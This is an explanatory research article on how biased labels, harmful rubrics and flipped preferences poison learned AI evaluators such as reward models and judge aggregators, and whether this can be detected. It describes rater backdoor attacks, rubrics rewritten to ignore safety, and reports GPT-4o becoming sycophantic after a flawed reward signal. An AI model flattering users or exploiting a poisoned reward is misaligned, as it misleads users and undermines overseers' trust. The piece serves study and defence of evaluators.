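# How biased labels and bad rubrics poison learned AI evaluators, and whether the poisoning can be detected

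## How learned evaluators are trained and where poisoning can enter

AI systems produce far more answers than people can grade, so developers train other models, called learned evaluators, to do the grading. A learned evaluator learns from ratings or comparisons, then scores the outputs of AI systems by itself. Developers use these evaluators to compare models, to decide which of several models should answer a user's question, and to supply the reward when they train a new model, which learns to produce whatever the evaluator scores highly. Poisoning is the distortion of a learned evaluator through the labels it learns from, the judges whose scores it takes as input, or the written instructions those judges follow. Some poisoning is deliberate, but much of it is probably unintentional.

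One small system contains all the parts of a learned evaluator. It began as a 48-hour hackathon project, which José Faustino and three colleagues described in July 2025 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. That October it became a workshop paper, *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025). The researchers prompted language models to act as ten judges, each scoring an answer to a question from 0.0 to 4.0 on a single quality, such as truthfulness, harmlessness, clarity or creativity. A small model then uses the ten scores to predict the overall rating a person would give. The researchers trained it on simulated ratings, which they produced by having a large language model play 14 characters, among them a child, a professor and a chief executive, and rate answers in character.

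The overall score can be wrong because one of the 14 characters likes dangerous advice. It can also be wrong when all 14 are sensible, if someone has rewritten the harmlessness judge's instructions so that safety no longer counts. A user who sees only the overall score cannot tell which of the two happened.

### Judges, rubrics and the three kinds of learned evaluator

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores one answer, compares two, or ranks several. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) writes it as a function, $R = P_\theta(X_n, C)$, where $X_n$ is the $n$ items under evaluation, $C$ is the context given to the judge with them, and $R$ is the verdict. The verdict therefore depends on the model's parameters $\theta$ and the text in $C$ as well as on the items being judged.

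The most important part of that text is the rubric, a term from educational testing for the written criteria that set what earns a high score and how the judge should use its scale. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, say a rubric should state its criteria in plain language, have a clear structure, be divided into separate units, and allow someone else to apply it and get the same result. The truthfulness rubric of Sprejer and colleagues has five bands, from "grossly false" to "exemplary", and caps the score at 0.9 for any answer with a demonstrably false core claim. Without that cap, an answer with one dangerous falsehood among many true statements might land in the band for mostly correct answers.

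A judge that merely follows a prompt has not learned its standard from ratings, so it does not count as a learned evaluator here. Three kinds of model do:

- A reward model learns from preference comparisons, and its score then serves to train another model. Researchers call that other model the policy.
- A fine-tuned judge is an LLM judge that has had extra training on a set of preferences. According to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), this training makes most such judges more robust, though they also inherit the biases of the people who supplied the labels.
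- A judge aggregator is the small model in the example above, which turns several judges' scores into one.

Sprejer and colleagues built two versions of their aggregator. The first is a generalized additive model, which fits a separate smooth curve to each judge's score and adds up the ten results, so anyone can plot each judge's contribution. The second is a small neural network with one hidden layer, which can pick up interactions between judges but is harder to interpret.

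### Learning from comparisons and learning from scores

Reward models mostly learn from pairs. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the usual way to turn such marks into scores, the Bradley-Terry model. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, then the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

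$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the model so as to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. The loss is small when the model already puts the chosen answer ahead and large when it has the two the wrong way round. This has a consequence for poisoning. Take a pair in which the model scores the better answer two points higher. A correct label pulls on that gap with a force of about 0.12 (the slope of the loss), while a reversed label pulls the other way with a force of about 0.88. Label for label, then, a reversal on a clear case moves the model roughly seven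 times as much as a confirmation does.

An aggregator learns from scores instead. Write $s_i^{(k)}$ for the score that judge $k$ gives to answer $i$, and $y_i$ for the rating that the aggregator should reproduce. Training looks for the function $f_\theta$ with the smallest average squared error:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(f_\theta\big(s_i^{(1)},\dots,s_i^{(10)}\big) - y_i\Big)^2.$$

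The best prediction under this objective is the mean rating of all answers with the same ten scores. A bad rater's effect therefore depends on their share of the labels and how far off those labels are. If 14 characters rate equally often, and 13 would give a certain kind of answer a 3 while the other would give it a 10, the aggregator should learn to predict 3.5.

Reward models, like aggregators, can be trained with squared error. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compares reward models trained this way to predict ratings of attributes such as helpfulness with others trained on comparisons using the Bradley-Terry loss. The two objectives are vulnerable to different faults in the labels. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no probability. A harsh rater who would take two points off every answer still prefers the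 same answers, so the harshness does no damage. Under squared error, the two-point deduction becomes part of the target the model learns to predict. A rater who prefers flattering answers to accurate ones does damage under both objectives.

### Where a fault can enter

Poisoning can enter most directly through the training labels. Both objectives treat the labels as correct and have no way to identify a mistaken rating. If the ratings reward dangerous advice and the judges' scores carry enough information to recognize it, an aggregator that optimizes either objective will reward it too.

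A judge can also introduce a fault. Faustino describes a "contaminated" judge that scores bad answers highly while all the others score them low, and notes that a system that takes the highest score would pass the bad answer. For example, if nine judges give an unsafe answer 0.5 and the contaminated judge gives it 4.0, the maximum is 4.0 and the mean is 0.85. Averaging limits the damage here because the other nine judges are sound. The forum post makes the stronger claim that the biases of enough independent judges should cancel out. That requires the judges' errors to be independent, and Sprejer and colleagues themselves warn that judges can make correlated mistakes.

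Unlike a plain average, a learned aggregator can compare each judge's scores with the training labels. If the labels are sound and a judge's scores are unrelated to them, the aggregator can learn to give that judge little weight. But this works only for faults present during training. If someone changes a judge afterwards, the aggregator keeps the weight it learned for the old version.

The rubric should be considered separately from the judge model because anyone with access to the prompt can change the rubric without touching the model. The repair also differs, since fixing a rubric means editing text rather than replacing a model. A rubric can do harm even when its author means well. Chen and colleagues report that naively generated rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, a test set for LLM judges, from 55.6% with no rubric to 42.9%.

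A faulty rubric can also corrupt preference labels, because developers often use LLM judges to write the labels for the next round of training. Chen and colleagues stress that correcting the rubric later does not repair a model that has already learned from those labels.

### Careless raters, skewed raters and attackers

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gave an early account of the different reasons raters might give the same wrong label. Some raters make mistakes because they lack time, attention or care, and being paid per item encourages them to cut corners. Others honestly report preferences that are harmful or biased. Some may also attack the model deliberately, for instance by preferring harmful behaviour whenever a certain phrase appears. This plants a backdoor, a fault that stays hidden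 until the phrase is used. At the time, Casper and colleagues thought it unclear how feasible such attacks were.

Sincere but skewed user preferences have already caused trouble in a widely used product. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and angry impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users presumably meant what they clicked, but such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this change and others together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Tests on a small group of users before the release had looked good, perhaps partly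 because they too relied in part on what users liked.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a faulty reward signal that the company had designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. A staff audit found that, in 76.2% of the datasets, the signal scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without those words. Nobody had asked for these words, and the habit of using them spread to answers outside that personality. OpenAI did not specify whether a prompted judge or a trained reward model produced the signal, so the case is hard to assign to one entry point.

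The cause matters for detection because errors of different kinds behave differently when there are many of them. Suppose that $n$ raters score an answer, each with an independent random error of variance $v$ and all with a shared bias $b$. The expected squared error of their average is

$$b^2 + \frac{v}{n}.$$

Adding raters shrinks the second term but not the first. With $v = 9$, $b = 1$ and a hundred raters, randomness contributes 0.09 and bias contributes 1. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the corresponding argument for comparisons. They suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' judgments in the same direction, and that averaging would not remove this shift even if the raters never influenced one another. They present a plan for testing this hypothesis but have not measured the effect.

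Careless labels can do harm even in large datasets, because raters' errors seem to be lopsided and so don't fully cancel. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets of human ratings and found that inconsistency leaned in particular directions. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale, a shift that pure noise is unlikely to have caused. Simulations can miss this effect. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) distinguishes raters who assign arbitrary labels from raters who consistently misjudge how strong a preference is, but it simulates the consistent misjudgment by moving each label one step up or down at random. The simulated errors therefore largely cancel, which a real rater's consistent errors would not do.

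Asking the same question twice can expose careless raters, because their answers will often differ. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that this check misses a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something else. Finding such a rater requires comparing their ratings with those of other raters or with trusted labels, a small set of ratings known to follow the intended standard. But the comparison shows only that the rater differs. Whether the difference is a fault or a legitimate minority view depends on whose preferences the evaluator is supposed to represent, and statistics can't settle that. An attacker is harder still to detect, because they can pass both checks by rating honestly and consistently on everything except the few cases that matter.

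The contamination rate, the share of labels or judges that is distorted, is a poor guide to harm unless we also know the cause of the distortion. Small, independent errors in 30 per cent of labels may do less harm than errors in a much smaller share that all lean in the same direction on the same kind of question.

### The two questions of July 2025

The forum post ended with a list of untried experiments. One concerned the labels: "Can one bad person preference from the ground truth data poison the model?" Here "ground truth" means the ratings that the aggregator learns to reproduce. Another question was whether an aggregator trained only on ratings from a single person with unsafe preferences would learn those preferences or be robust to them.

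They also asked whether the aggregator would withstand a judge whose rubric says to disregard safety altogether, and "Can our model detect what judges have bad rubrics?" Faustino argued that if the ratings are sound, the aggregator should in theory learn to treat a bad judge's high score as a low one. Someone inspecting the aggregator could then identify that judge by its downward-sloping curve. But this works only if the judge's scores are reliably wrong. A judge that ignores safety may still reward clear and accurate writing, so its curve could slope upward like the others.

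In their discussion of safety, the authors warn under the heading "Poisoning-the-well" that the ratings of one person with bad preferences, or one judge with a bad rubric, might corrupt the whole aggregator. The October paper studied part of this risk, but with milder faults. Its biased raters were too generous, too harsh, erratic or reluctant to give extreme scores, and its biased judges used their scales wrongly, but no rater or judge preferred unsafe answers.

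## How skewed ratings change a judge aggregator

In the October paper, Sprejer and colleagues ran an experiment with bad ratings on a system small enough to follow from start to finish. They took 2,000 prompt-answer pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers written by language models.

To rate each answer, they drew one of the 14 characters at random and had Meta's large language model Llama 3.1 405B play it. The prompt gave the character's name and a line about its tastes. The lawyer, for instance, wants precise language and attention to edge cases, while the child wants simple, encouraging explanations. The model then rated the answer with a whole number from 0 to 10. Unlike the judges, the characters had no rubric and were told only to use their own taste.

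The ten judges scored the same 2,000 answers. The researchers trained both versions of the aggregator on 1,600 of them and tested them on the other 400. The generalized additive model (GAM) builds each judge's curve from five to ten simple pieces, with a penalty that keeps the curve smooth. The neural network's hidden layer has 32 to 128 units.

### Accuracy with clean ratings

The paper measures accuracy by R², the share of the variation in the ratings that the predictions account for. If $y_i$ is the rating of answer $i$, $\hat y_i$ the prediction and $\bar y$ the average rating, then

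$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}.$$

Perfect predictions give 1. Guessing the average rating every time gives 0, and doing worse than that gives a negative number.

| Method | R² with clean ratings |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.578 |
| GAM | 0.575 |
| Linear regression | 0.544 |
| Mean of the ten judges, rescaled to 0–10 | 0.498 |
| Best single judge, rescaled to 0–10 | 0.353 |

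The network's lead over the GAM is too small to be meaningful, since an R² of this size has a standard error of roughly 0.03 on 400 answers. The linear regression fits only a slope and an intercept to a judge's score or to the judges' mean, yet it closes more than half the R² gap between the rescaled mean and the GAM. Much of the aggregator's gain from training therefore seems to come from learning how the raters use their scale, and a rater who uses the scale oddly can distort what it learns.

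Much of the remaining error comes from disagreement among the characters. The aggregator does not know whether the child or the professor rated a given answer, so it cannot predict the difference between them. When Sprejer and colleagues used the average of all 14 ratings as the target instead, the GAM reached 0.695. (An appendix describes this average as the standard label, but the main text makes clear that the 0.575 comes from single characters drawn at random.)

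### Three kinds of distorted rater

The researchers then replaced a growing fraction of the characters with distorted versions of themselves. With 14 characters, each replacement adds about 7 percentage points to the contamination rate. They tried three distortions:

- Shifted ratings: the rater scores answers up to two points higher or lower than they really think.
- Random noise: each rating moves by a random amount, which the paper gives as "±3 points of standard random variation".
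- A compressed scale: the rater avoids extremes, so that ratings from 0 to 10 end up between 2 and 8.

The paper reports that R² stayed above 0.50 with random noise even at 30% contamination. Shifted ratings lowered R² more, and compressed ratings lowered it the most, to below 0.40 at 50% contamination. The paper shows results at other contamination rates only as curves, without exact values.

The figure's caption is more cautious than the text. It describes performance under random noise as stable only until 15%, and overall performance as reasonable up to 20%. Both accounts can be true, since a curve may start to fall at 15% and still be above 0.50 at 30%. But they would give a developer different answers about how much noise is safe.

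An R² below 0.40 is worse than the 0.498 of the rescaled mean, which uses no ratings. When half the raters' ratings are distorted in these ways, the developer would do better to average the judges' scores than to train an aggregator.

### Why noise averages out and a shared skew does not

The difference between noise and skew follows from the squared error, under which the best prediction is the mean rating of all answers with the same ten judge scores $s$. Suppose that a fraction $e$ of those ratings comes from bad raters, whose average is $b(s)$, and the rest from good raters, whose average is $m(s)$. The best prediction is then

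$$f^*(s) = (1-e)\,m(s) + e\,b(s) = m(s) + e\,\big[b(s)-m(s)\big].$$

This is a weighted mixture of the two averages. If the bad raters add random noise that averages zero, they have the same average as the good raters, so $b(s) = m(s)$ and the target does not move. The noise makes the target harder to estimate, but more data fixes that. If the bad raters all add two points, then $b(s) = m(s) + 2$ and the target moves by $2e$, however much data there is.

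(Noise on a bounded scale is not quite harmless. If the researchers cut noisy ratings off at 0 and 10, a rating of 10 could only go down, and the noise would act partly like compression.)

The formula also predicts the loss in R² on clean test labels, which is the average of $e^2[b(s)-m(s)]^2$ (the increase in squared error) divided by the variance of the ratings. Faustino reported a squared error of 3.06 and an R² of 0.57 for an earlier version with eight characters and 10,000 answers, which implies a variance of about 7.1. If the October ratings vary about as much, 50% contamination by raters who all add two points should lower the GAM's R² from 0.575 to about 0.43. At about 37% contamination, the GAM's R² would equal that of the rescaled mean. These estimates assume that the shifts all go in the same direction. If half the shifted raters were harsh and half generous, their shifts would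 cancel out.

Compression fits the formula less well. Squeezing the scale evenly turns a rating of $y$ into $2 + 0.6y$, which leaves a 5 where it is and moves a 9 to 7.4. At 50% contamination, the aggregator should therefore predict 8.2 instead of 9. Unless the average rating is close to one end of the scale, that should lower R² by less than 0.05, much less than a uniform shift does. Yet the paper found that compression did the most harm of the three. Smaller variation among the October ratings could explain why shifted ratings did more harm than predicted, but not why compression was worst. The paper does not explain this either, so the result probably needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

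### Were the test ratings clean?

Sprejer and colleagues write that they contaminated the training data but do not say whether the 400 test ratings stayed clean. An aggregator that has learned a bias looks better when the test ratings share it. If half the ratings in both the training and test sets were two points too high, the GAM's R² should be about 0.50, compared with 0.43 on a clean test set.

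The paper reports an R² above 0.50, which is some evidence that the test set was clean. If "±3 points" means a standard deviation of three, noise in 30% of the test ratings would by itself have lowered R² to about 0.42, because no model can predict random noise. But if the noise was spread evenly between −3 and +3, its variance is only a third as large, and R² would be about 0.51 even with a contaminated test set.

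### A large fall in R² may not change any ranking

Adding the same amount to every prediction or compressing the scale evenly doesn't change how the answers rank. So the two distortions that lowered R² the most might leave the aggregator choosing the same answer from almost every pair. We can't check this because the paper reports no measure of ranking. Whether the distortions matter depends on how a developer uses the score. An upward shift would let worse answers through if the developer releases every answer scoring above 7, but it would make little difference if the developer picks the best of several answers.

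This probably explains why *Beyond Binary Preferences* found the opposite order of severity. It trained reward models on graded preferences and tested them on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. Moving labels one step up or down at random barely changed average accuracy, which stayed between 80.8% and 84.6% at every contamination rate, against 84.3% with clean labels. Replacing labels with random ones did more harm. Accuracy fell to 80.4% with a quarter of the labels random, 75.7% with half and 72.2% with three quarters. It dropped close to a coin flip, at 53.2%, only when every label was random.

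The mixture formula may explain why the decline was so slow. Random labels have the same average for good and bad answers, so they shrink the difference between the two without reversing it. On the safety questions, accuracy was still 87.8% with half the labels random. That is reassuring about careless raters, but it is little evidence about raters who dislike safe answers, because their errors consistently favor unsafe ones.

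Sprejer and colleagues did not test such raters either, because their three distortions take the same form whatever the answer says. Their raters were also simulated. One language model played all 14 characters, so they may share habits that 14 people would not, and the paper warns of circularity when language models supply both the ratings and the judges' scores. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* likewise treats the ratings of simulated people as imperfect stand-ins for human ones. The experiment therefore leaves open the question from July, whether one person with bad preferences can poison the aggregator, though the mixture formula partly answers it.

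### One harmful rater among fourteen

Suppose that 13 of 14 raters give safe answers an 8 and unsafe ones a 2, a gap of six points. The remaining rater has the opposite taste and gives safe answers a 2 and unsafe ones an 8. All 14 rate equally often, and the judges' scores tell safe answers from unsafe ones. The aggregator then learns to predict

$$\frac{13\times 8 + 2}{14} \approx 7.57 \quad\text{for safe answers,}\qquad \frac{13\times 2 + 8}{14} \approx 2.43 \quad\text{for unsafe ones.}$$

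One harmful rater out of 14 shrinks the gap between safe answers and otherwise equal unsafe ones from 6 points to about 5.14, which is too little to make this aggregator prefer the unsafe ones. In general, the gap is $6(1-2e)$, where $e$ is the fraction of harmful raters, so seven of the 14 would close it and eight would reverse it.

But answers usually differ in more than safety. If an unsafe answer gains 5.5 points over a safe one for being clearer and more helpful, it loses when safety is worth 6 points and wins when safety is worth 5.14. Some decisions therefore change long before contamination reaches 50%.

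The 50% threshold also depends on both sides feeling equally strongly. If the good raters separate safe from unsafe answers by $g$ points and the bad raters separate them by $G$ points in the opposite direction, the order reverses once

$$e > \frac{g}{g+G}.$$

If good raters score mildly ($g = 2$) and bad ones score extremely ($G = 10$), the threshold is about 17%, so three bad raters out of 14 would exceed it. A developer can limit this by asking for comparisons instead of scores, since a comparison that records only the winner gives no rater extra weight.

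### The share that counts is local

The calculations so far assume that bad ratings are spread evenly over all answers. But $e$ in the formula is the share of bad ratings among answers with the same scores, and that share can be far larger than in the whole dataset.

Suppose that each of 14 raters labels 100 answers, and that 20 of the 1,400 answers concern doses of medicine. Safe answers deserve an 8 and unsafe ones a 2, but one rater, who labels 15 of the 20 answers about doses, swaps these scores on them and rates everything else normally. About 1% of all labels are then wrong, but 75% of the labels on this topic are. If the evaluator can recognize the topic, it learns to give its safe answers 3.5 and its unsafe ones 6.5, which turns a six-point gap in favor of safe answers into a three-point gap against them.

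The usual test might well miss this. A test set of 400 answers would contain about six on the topic, and the reversal would lower R² by about 0.04, not much more than the standard error. If the same rater had also labelled most of those six answers, R² would barely fall.

An aggregator has some protection here because its only inputs are ten scores. It pools the medical answers with all other answers that have similar scores, and the good ratings of those other answers dilute the bad ones. A reward model takes the text as input, so it can learn a rule for medical questions alone. But bad ratings can still skew the aggregator where a pattern of scores is rare. If few answers get a very low harmlessness score, the ratings of those few determine the low end of the harmlessness curve, and one rater could supply most of them. The neural network can also learn a rule for a combination of scores,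 such as low harmlessness with high clarity, while the GAM cannot.

Sprejer and colleagues assigned characters to answers at random, which keeps the local share close to the global one in any large group of answers. Projects with human raters often have good reasons not to assign them at random. MultiPref, a dataset that *ResponseRank* (2025) uses, contains 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators. Each comparison has four annotations, two of them from experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field. Choosing experts by field should improve the labels, but fewer people can then label each field.

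The four annotations give some protection if four different people supply them. One harmful expert can then account for at most a quarter of the labels on a topic, and a majority vote would often overrule that expert. Each comparison is less protected when a developer trains on only one annotation. *ResponseRank* does this, picking one of the four at random to imitate how developers typically collect preferences. No other label can then contradict a bad one, although the expert's expected share of the labels on the topic is still at most a quarter.

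A large pool of annotators does not remove the problem either. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected preferences from 3,603 people in five countries. The median annotator completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249, at most about half a per cent of the total, so no individual had much influence over the whole dataset. But the median annotator made 67 comparisons. If all of them were on one topic with fewer than 134 comparisons, that annotator would have supplied a majority of the topic's labels. To know whether a topic is at risk, a developer would have to count its labels by annotator.

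### The same calculation for comparisons

For reward models trained on comparisons, the bad label is usually a flip, which marks the worse answer as the better one. If good raters prefer an answer with probability $p$ and a fraction $e$ of labels is flipped at random, the labels will favour that answer with probability

$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $e = 0.1$, this gives $0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82$. So flipping 10% of the labels turns a 90% preference into an 82% one. In the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap is the logarithm of the odds, so it falls by nearly a third, from 2.20 to 1.52.

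Flipped labels weaken clear preferences the most. When a fraction $e = 0.1$ of the labels is flipped, a 99% preference becomes 89.2%, which cuts the log-odds gap by more than half, while a 60% preference becomes 58%, which cuts it by a fifth. Since $p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)(p-\tfrac12)$, the order stays the same until half the labels are flipped, as in the inverted-ratings example.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained Bradley-Terry reward models on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons from Anthropic, with between 0% and 50% of the labels flipped at random. The average score gap shrank steadily as more labels were flipped, but accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points at 10% and did not reach chance until 50%. The researchers note that such a small drop is unlikely to prompt anyone to check the data. They also report that 11% of the model's preferences reversed when 10% of the labels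 were flipped, so individual judgments were damaged more than the accuracy suggests.

At 50%, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.39 with answer length, compared with 0.16 for the model trained on clean labels. Labels at 50% carry no information, so in theory the model should learn nothing from them, but a model trained on such labels can apparently come to rely on a superficial feature like length.

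*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) found similar resilience in direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy on comparisons without building a separate reward model. DPO's accuracy on the same Anthropic data was 63.3% with clean labels, 62.9% with 20% of labels flipped at random and 57.0% with 40% flipped at random. Someone who chose which labels to flip could do more damage than the same number of random flips.

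If a developer knows the flip rate and the flips are random, the formula can be run backwards:

$$p = \frac{p' - e}{1 - 2e}.$$

Applying this to the 82% recovers the original 90%. A variant of DPO called rDPO uses this idea, and it helps somewhat. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared models trained on flipped labels with one trained on clean labels. At the highest flip rate, the model trained with ordinary DPO won 34.5% of these comparisons and the one trained with rDPO won 40.0%, where 50% would mean a full recovery. The correction amplifies sampling error more as flips increase. At a flip rate of 40%, it divides by 0.2, which multiplies the error by five.

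Correcting for a global flip rate can also make a local fault worse. In the earlier example, one rater supplied 75% of the labels on a topic. If that rater reverses every label, and the safe answer should be preferred 90% of the time, the labels favour it only 30% of the time. A developer who believes that 10% of labels are flipped everywhere would adjust this to 25%, which is further from the true 90%.

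*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore gives each comparison its own flip probability, which a small logistic model estimates from features of the data. When the probability exceeds a threshold, the method reverses the label. It depends on features that reveal where the flips are. In the simulated tests, the researchers gave the model only length-based features so that it would not match the real pattern of errors too well. Such features would be unlikely to identify a rater who makes mistakes only about medicine doses.

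## What a judge with a harmful rubric does to an aggregator

A bad judge changes the evidence an aggregator uses to make predictions, while biased ratings change the target it learns to predict. Training can sometimes make up for a bad judge. Sprejer and colleagues tested this by leaving the ratings alone and distorting the judges' scores in five ways: making the judges too critical, too generous or reluctant to use either end of the scale, or shifting their scores up or down by a fixed amount. The distortions were meant to imitate small changes in a judge's prompt or an update to the underlying model.

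The mean of the ten judges' scores lost up to 40% of its R², which would lower it from 0.498 to about 0.30. Adding half a point to every judge's score would do roughly the same damage if the ratings varied as much as in the July version. The GAM, the neural network and the linear regression stayed fairly stable under most of the distortions, and the GAM did best.

### Retraining probably explains the stability

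Sprejer and colleagues almost certainly retrained the aggregators on the distorted scores, although they do not say whether they did. They attribute the stability to the learned models estimating each judge's calibration and weight "during training", and a model trained on the original scores could not have learned to undo a distortion that came later.

The linear regression supports this reading. Both it and the rescaled mean predict the rating from the judges' mean with a straight line, and the rescaled mean's line has a slope of 2.5. Their R² values on clean scores differed by only 0.046, which implies that the regression's slope was at least 1.9. (The squared difference between the slopes, divided by the regression's squared slope, can be at most 0.046/0.544.) If the researchers had kept the old regression and added half a point to every judge's score, its predictions would have risen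 by about a point, compared with 1.25 points for the rescaled mean. Retraining the regression lowers its intercept, so its predictions stay the same.

The stability is not surprising when the aggregator is retrained. Suppose a distortion turns a score $s$ into $g(s)$, where $g$ always rises with $s$. An aggregator that used the curve $f(s)$ can learn $f(g^{-1}(\cdot))$ instead and make the same predictions. It loses information only where different scores become the same, for example when a judge becomes so lenient that every score above 3 turns into a 4.

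So the experiment shows that retraining the aggregator can correct for a judge's odd use of the scale. It doesn't show what happens when a judge drifts while the aggregator stays fixed, a situation that prompt changes and model updates would often create.

The five distortions also left each judge's ranking of the answers unchanged, whereas a truly harmful rubric would change it. Under the original harmlessness rubric, the judge puts direct instructions for violence or self-harm in the lowest band, scores each answer by its most severe safety problem, and gives the lower score when in doubt. A judge told to ignore these rules could rank a detailed dangerous answer above a cautious one. The October paper did not test such a rubric.

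### A panel of two judges

A made-up example with two judges shows what might happen. Suppose every answer has a true safety $s$ and a true clarity $c$. Both run from 0 to 4, average 2, vary equally and are unrelated to each other. Sound raters give the rating

$$y = 1.5\,s + c,$$

which runs from 0 to 10. One judge gives a safety score $A$, the other a clarity score $B$, and at first neither makes mistakes. A linear aggregator trained on these ratings learns to predict $1.5A + B$.

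A safe but less clear answer ($s = 3.5$, $c = 2$) should beat a dangerous but very clear one ($s = 0.5$, $c = 4$) by 2.5 points. The table gives the aggregator's scores when something goes wrong with the safety judge.

| Safety judge | Dangerous, clear answer | Safe, less clear answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4.75 | 7.25 |
| Reverses safety from the start | 4.75 | 7.25 |
| Ignores safety from the start | 7.00 | 5.00 |
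| Reverses safety on a fifth of questions from the start (scores on those questions) | 8.35 | 3.65 |
| Starts ignoring safety after training | 9.25 | 7.25 |

### A judge that reverses safety

If the safety judge's rubric turns the scale upside down, its score is $A = 4 - s$. The aggregator then learns to predict

$$6 - 1.5A + B,$$

which gives exactly the same results as before. This is Faustino's idea of treating a bad judge's high score as a low one. An average of the two judges, rescaled to 0–10, can't do this. It would give the dangerous answer 9.4 and the safe one 3.1.

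Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, proves a similar result for judges that vote on which of two answers is better. If the judges' errors are independent and judge $k$ is right with probability $p_k$, the best weight for its vote is

$$\log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}.$$

A judge that is right 70% of the time gets a weight of 0.85, and one that is right 30% of the time gets −0.85. They are equally useful, because reversing a vote that is usually wrong makes it usually right. Only a judge that is right half the time adds nothing.

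Li also reports experiments in which keeping weak judges improved the panel's probability estimates, but I put little weight on these results because the losses are hard to believe.

On JudgeBench, the full panel chose the right answer 73.9% of the time before recalibration. The loss of 0.016 afterwards would require the panel to give the right answer a probability of about 98%. A three-parameter adjustment should not achieve that unless nearly all the labels were the same. Li's practical advice is more cautious than the theorem because it includes filtering out judges that are reliably below chance.

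A plain mean has no negative weights, so a reversed judge always pulls it the wrong way. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, give a formula for the damage. If an answer deserves the score $y$, and judge $i$ fails with probability $\alpha_i$ and gives an average score of $\mu_i$ when it does, the expected mean of $N$ judges is

$$y + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i(\mu_i - y).$$

If one of ten safety judges always reverses its scores, an answer that deserves 0.5 gets 0.8 and one that deserves 3.5 gets 3.2. The gap between them shrinks from 3 points to 2.4.

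The learned aggregator does better only because the ratings show that the judge is wrong. If the raters share the harmful preference, so that $y = 6 - 1.5s + c$, the aggregator gives the reversed judge a weight of +1.5 and would give a sound safety judge −1.5. As in the earlier example with 14 raters, the sign flips only when such raters supply more than half the ratings.

A developer can therefore tell from the sign of a weight whether a judge agrees with the raters, but not which of them is at fault if they disagree. If the developer uses LLM judges to produce the ratings, the same bad rubric could affect both the ratings and a judge's scores, and that bad judge might then look like the best on the panel.

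### A judge that ignores safety

Now suppose the rubric makes the safety judge give every answer the same score. The aggregator can do no better than assume average safety, so it predicts $3 + B$ and prefers the dangerous answer. Its R² falls from 1 to 0.31. More ratings don't help, because two answers that differ only in safety now get identical scores, so any function of those scores gives them the same rating.

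A third judge can make up for some of the loss. If it measures safety with a random error as large as the variation in safety itself, the aggregator can recover half of that variation, and R² rises to 0.65.

Some of the rubrics in Sprejer and colleagues' panel overlap in this way. The lowest band of the truthfulness rubric includes unsafe medical or legal misinformation, and the lowest band of the helpfulness rubric includes suggesting harmful actions. But accurate instructions for something dangerous could score well on truthfulness, and so could an answer that reveals a private but correct home address. If the harmlessness judge stopped penalizing such answers, the other nine judges' scores might show little sign of the problem.

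### A judge that fails only on some questions

A judge can also be sound on most questions and harmful on a few. Suppose it reverses safety on a fifth of questions, spread evenly over safe and unsafe answers. For a given score $A$, the average true safety is

$$0.8A + 0.2(4-A) = 0.6A + 0.8,$$

so the aggregator learns to predict $0.9A + 1.2 + B$. The weight has fallen from 1.5 to 0.9 but is still positive. On the affected questions, the dangerous answer beats the safe one by 4.7 points. On the others, the safe answer's lead shrinks from 2.5 points to 0.7, because the aggregator now trusts the judge less even where it is right.

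A more flexible curve would not solve this. A safety score of 3.5 means a safe answer on most questions and a dangerous one on the rest, but a curve has to treat every 3.5 the same way. The neural network could do better if the other judges' scores showed which questions were affected, but scores for clarity and creativity may carry little information about the topic. Giving the aggregator the topic helps only if it can change the judge's weight by topic. One of Li's corrections takes the topic as an input, but it only moves the panel's combined estimate up or down, so it could not reverse the effect of a single judge's score.

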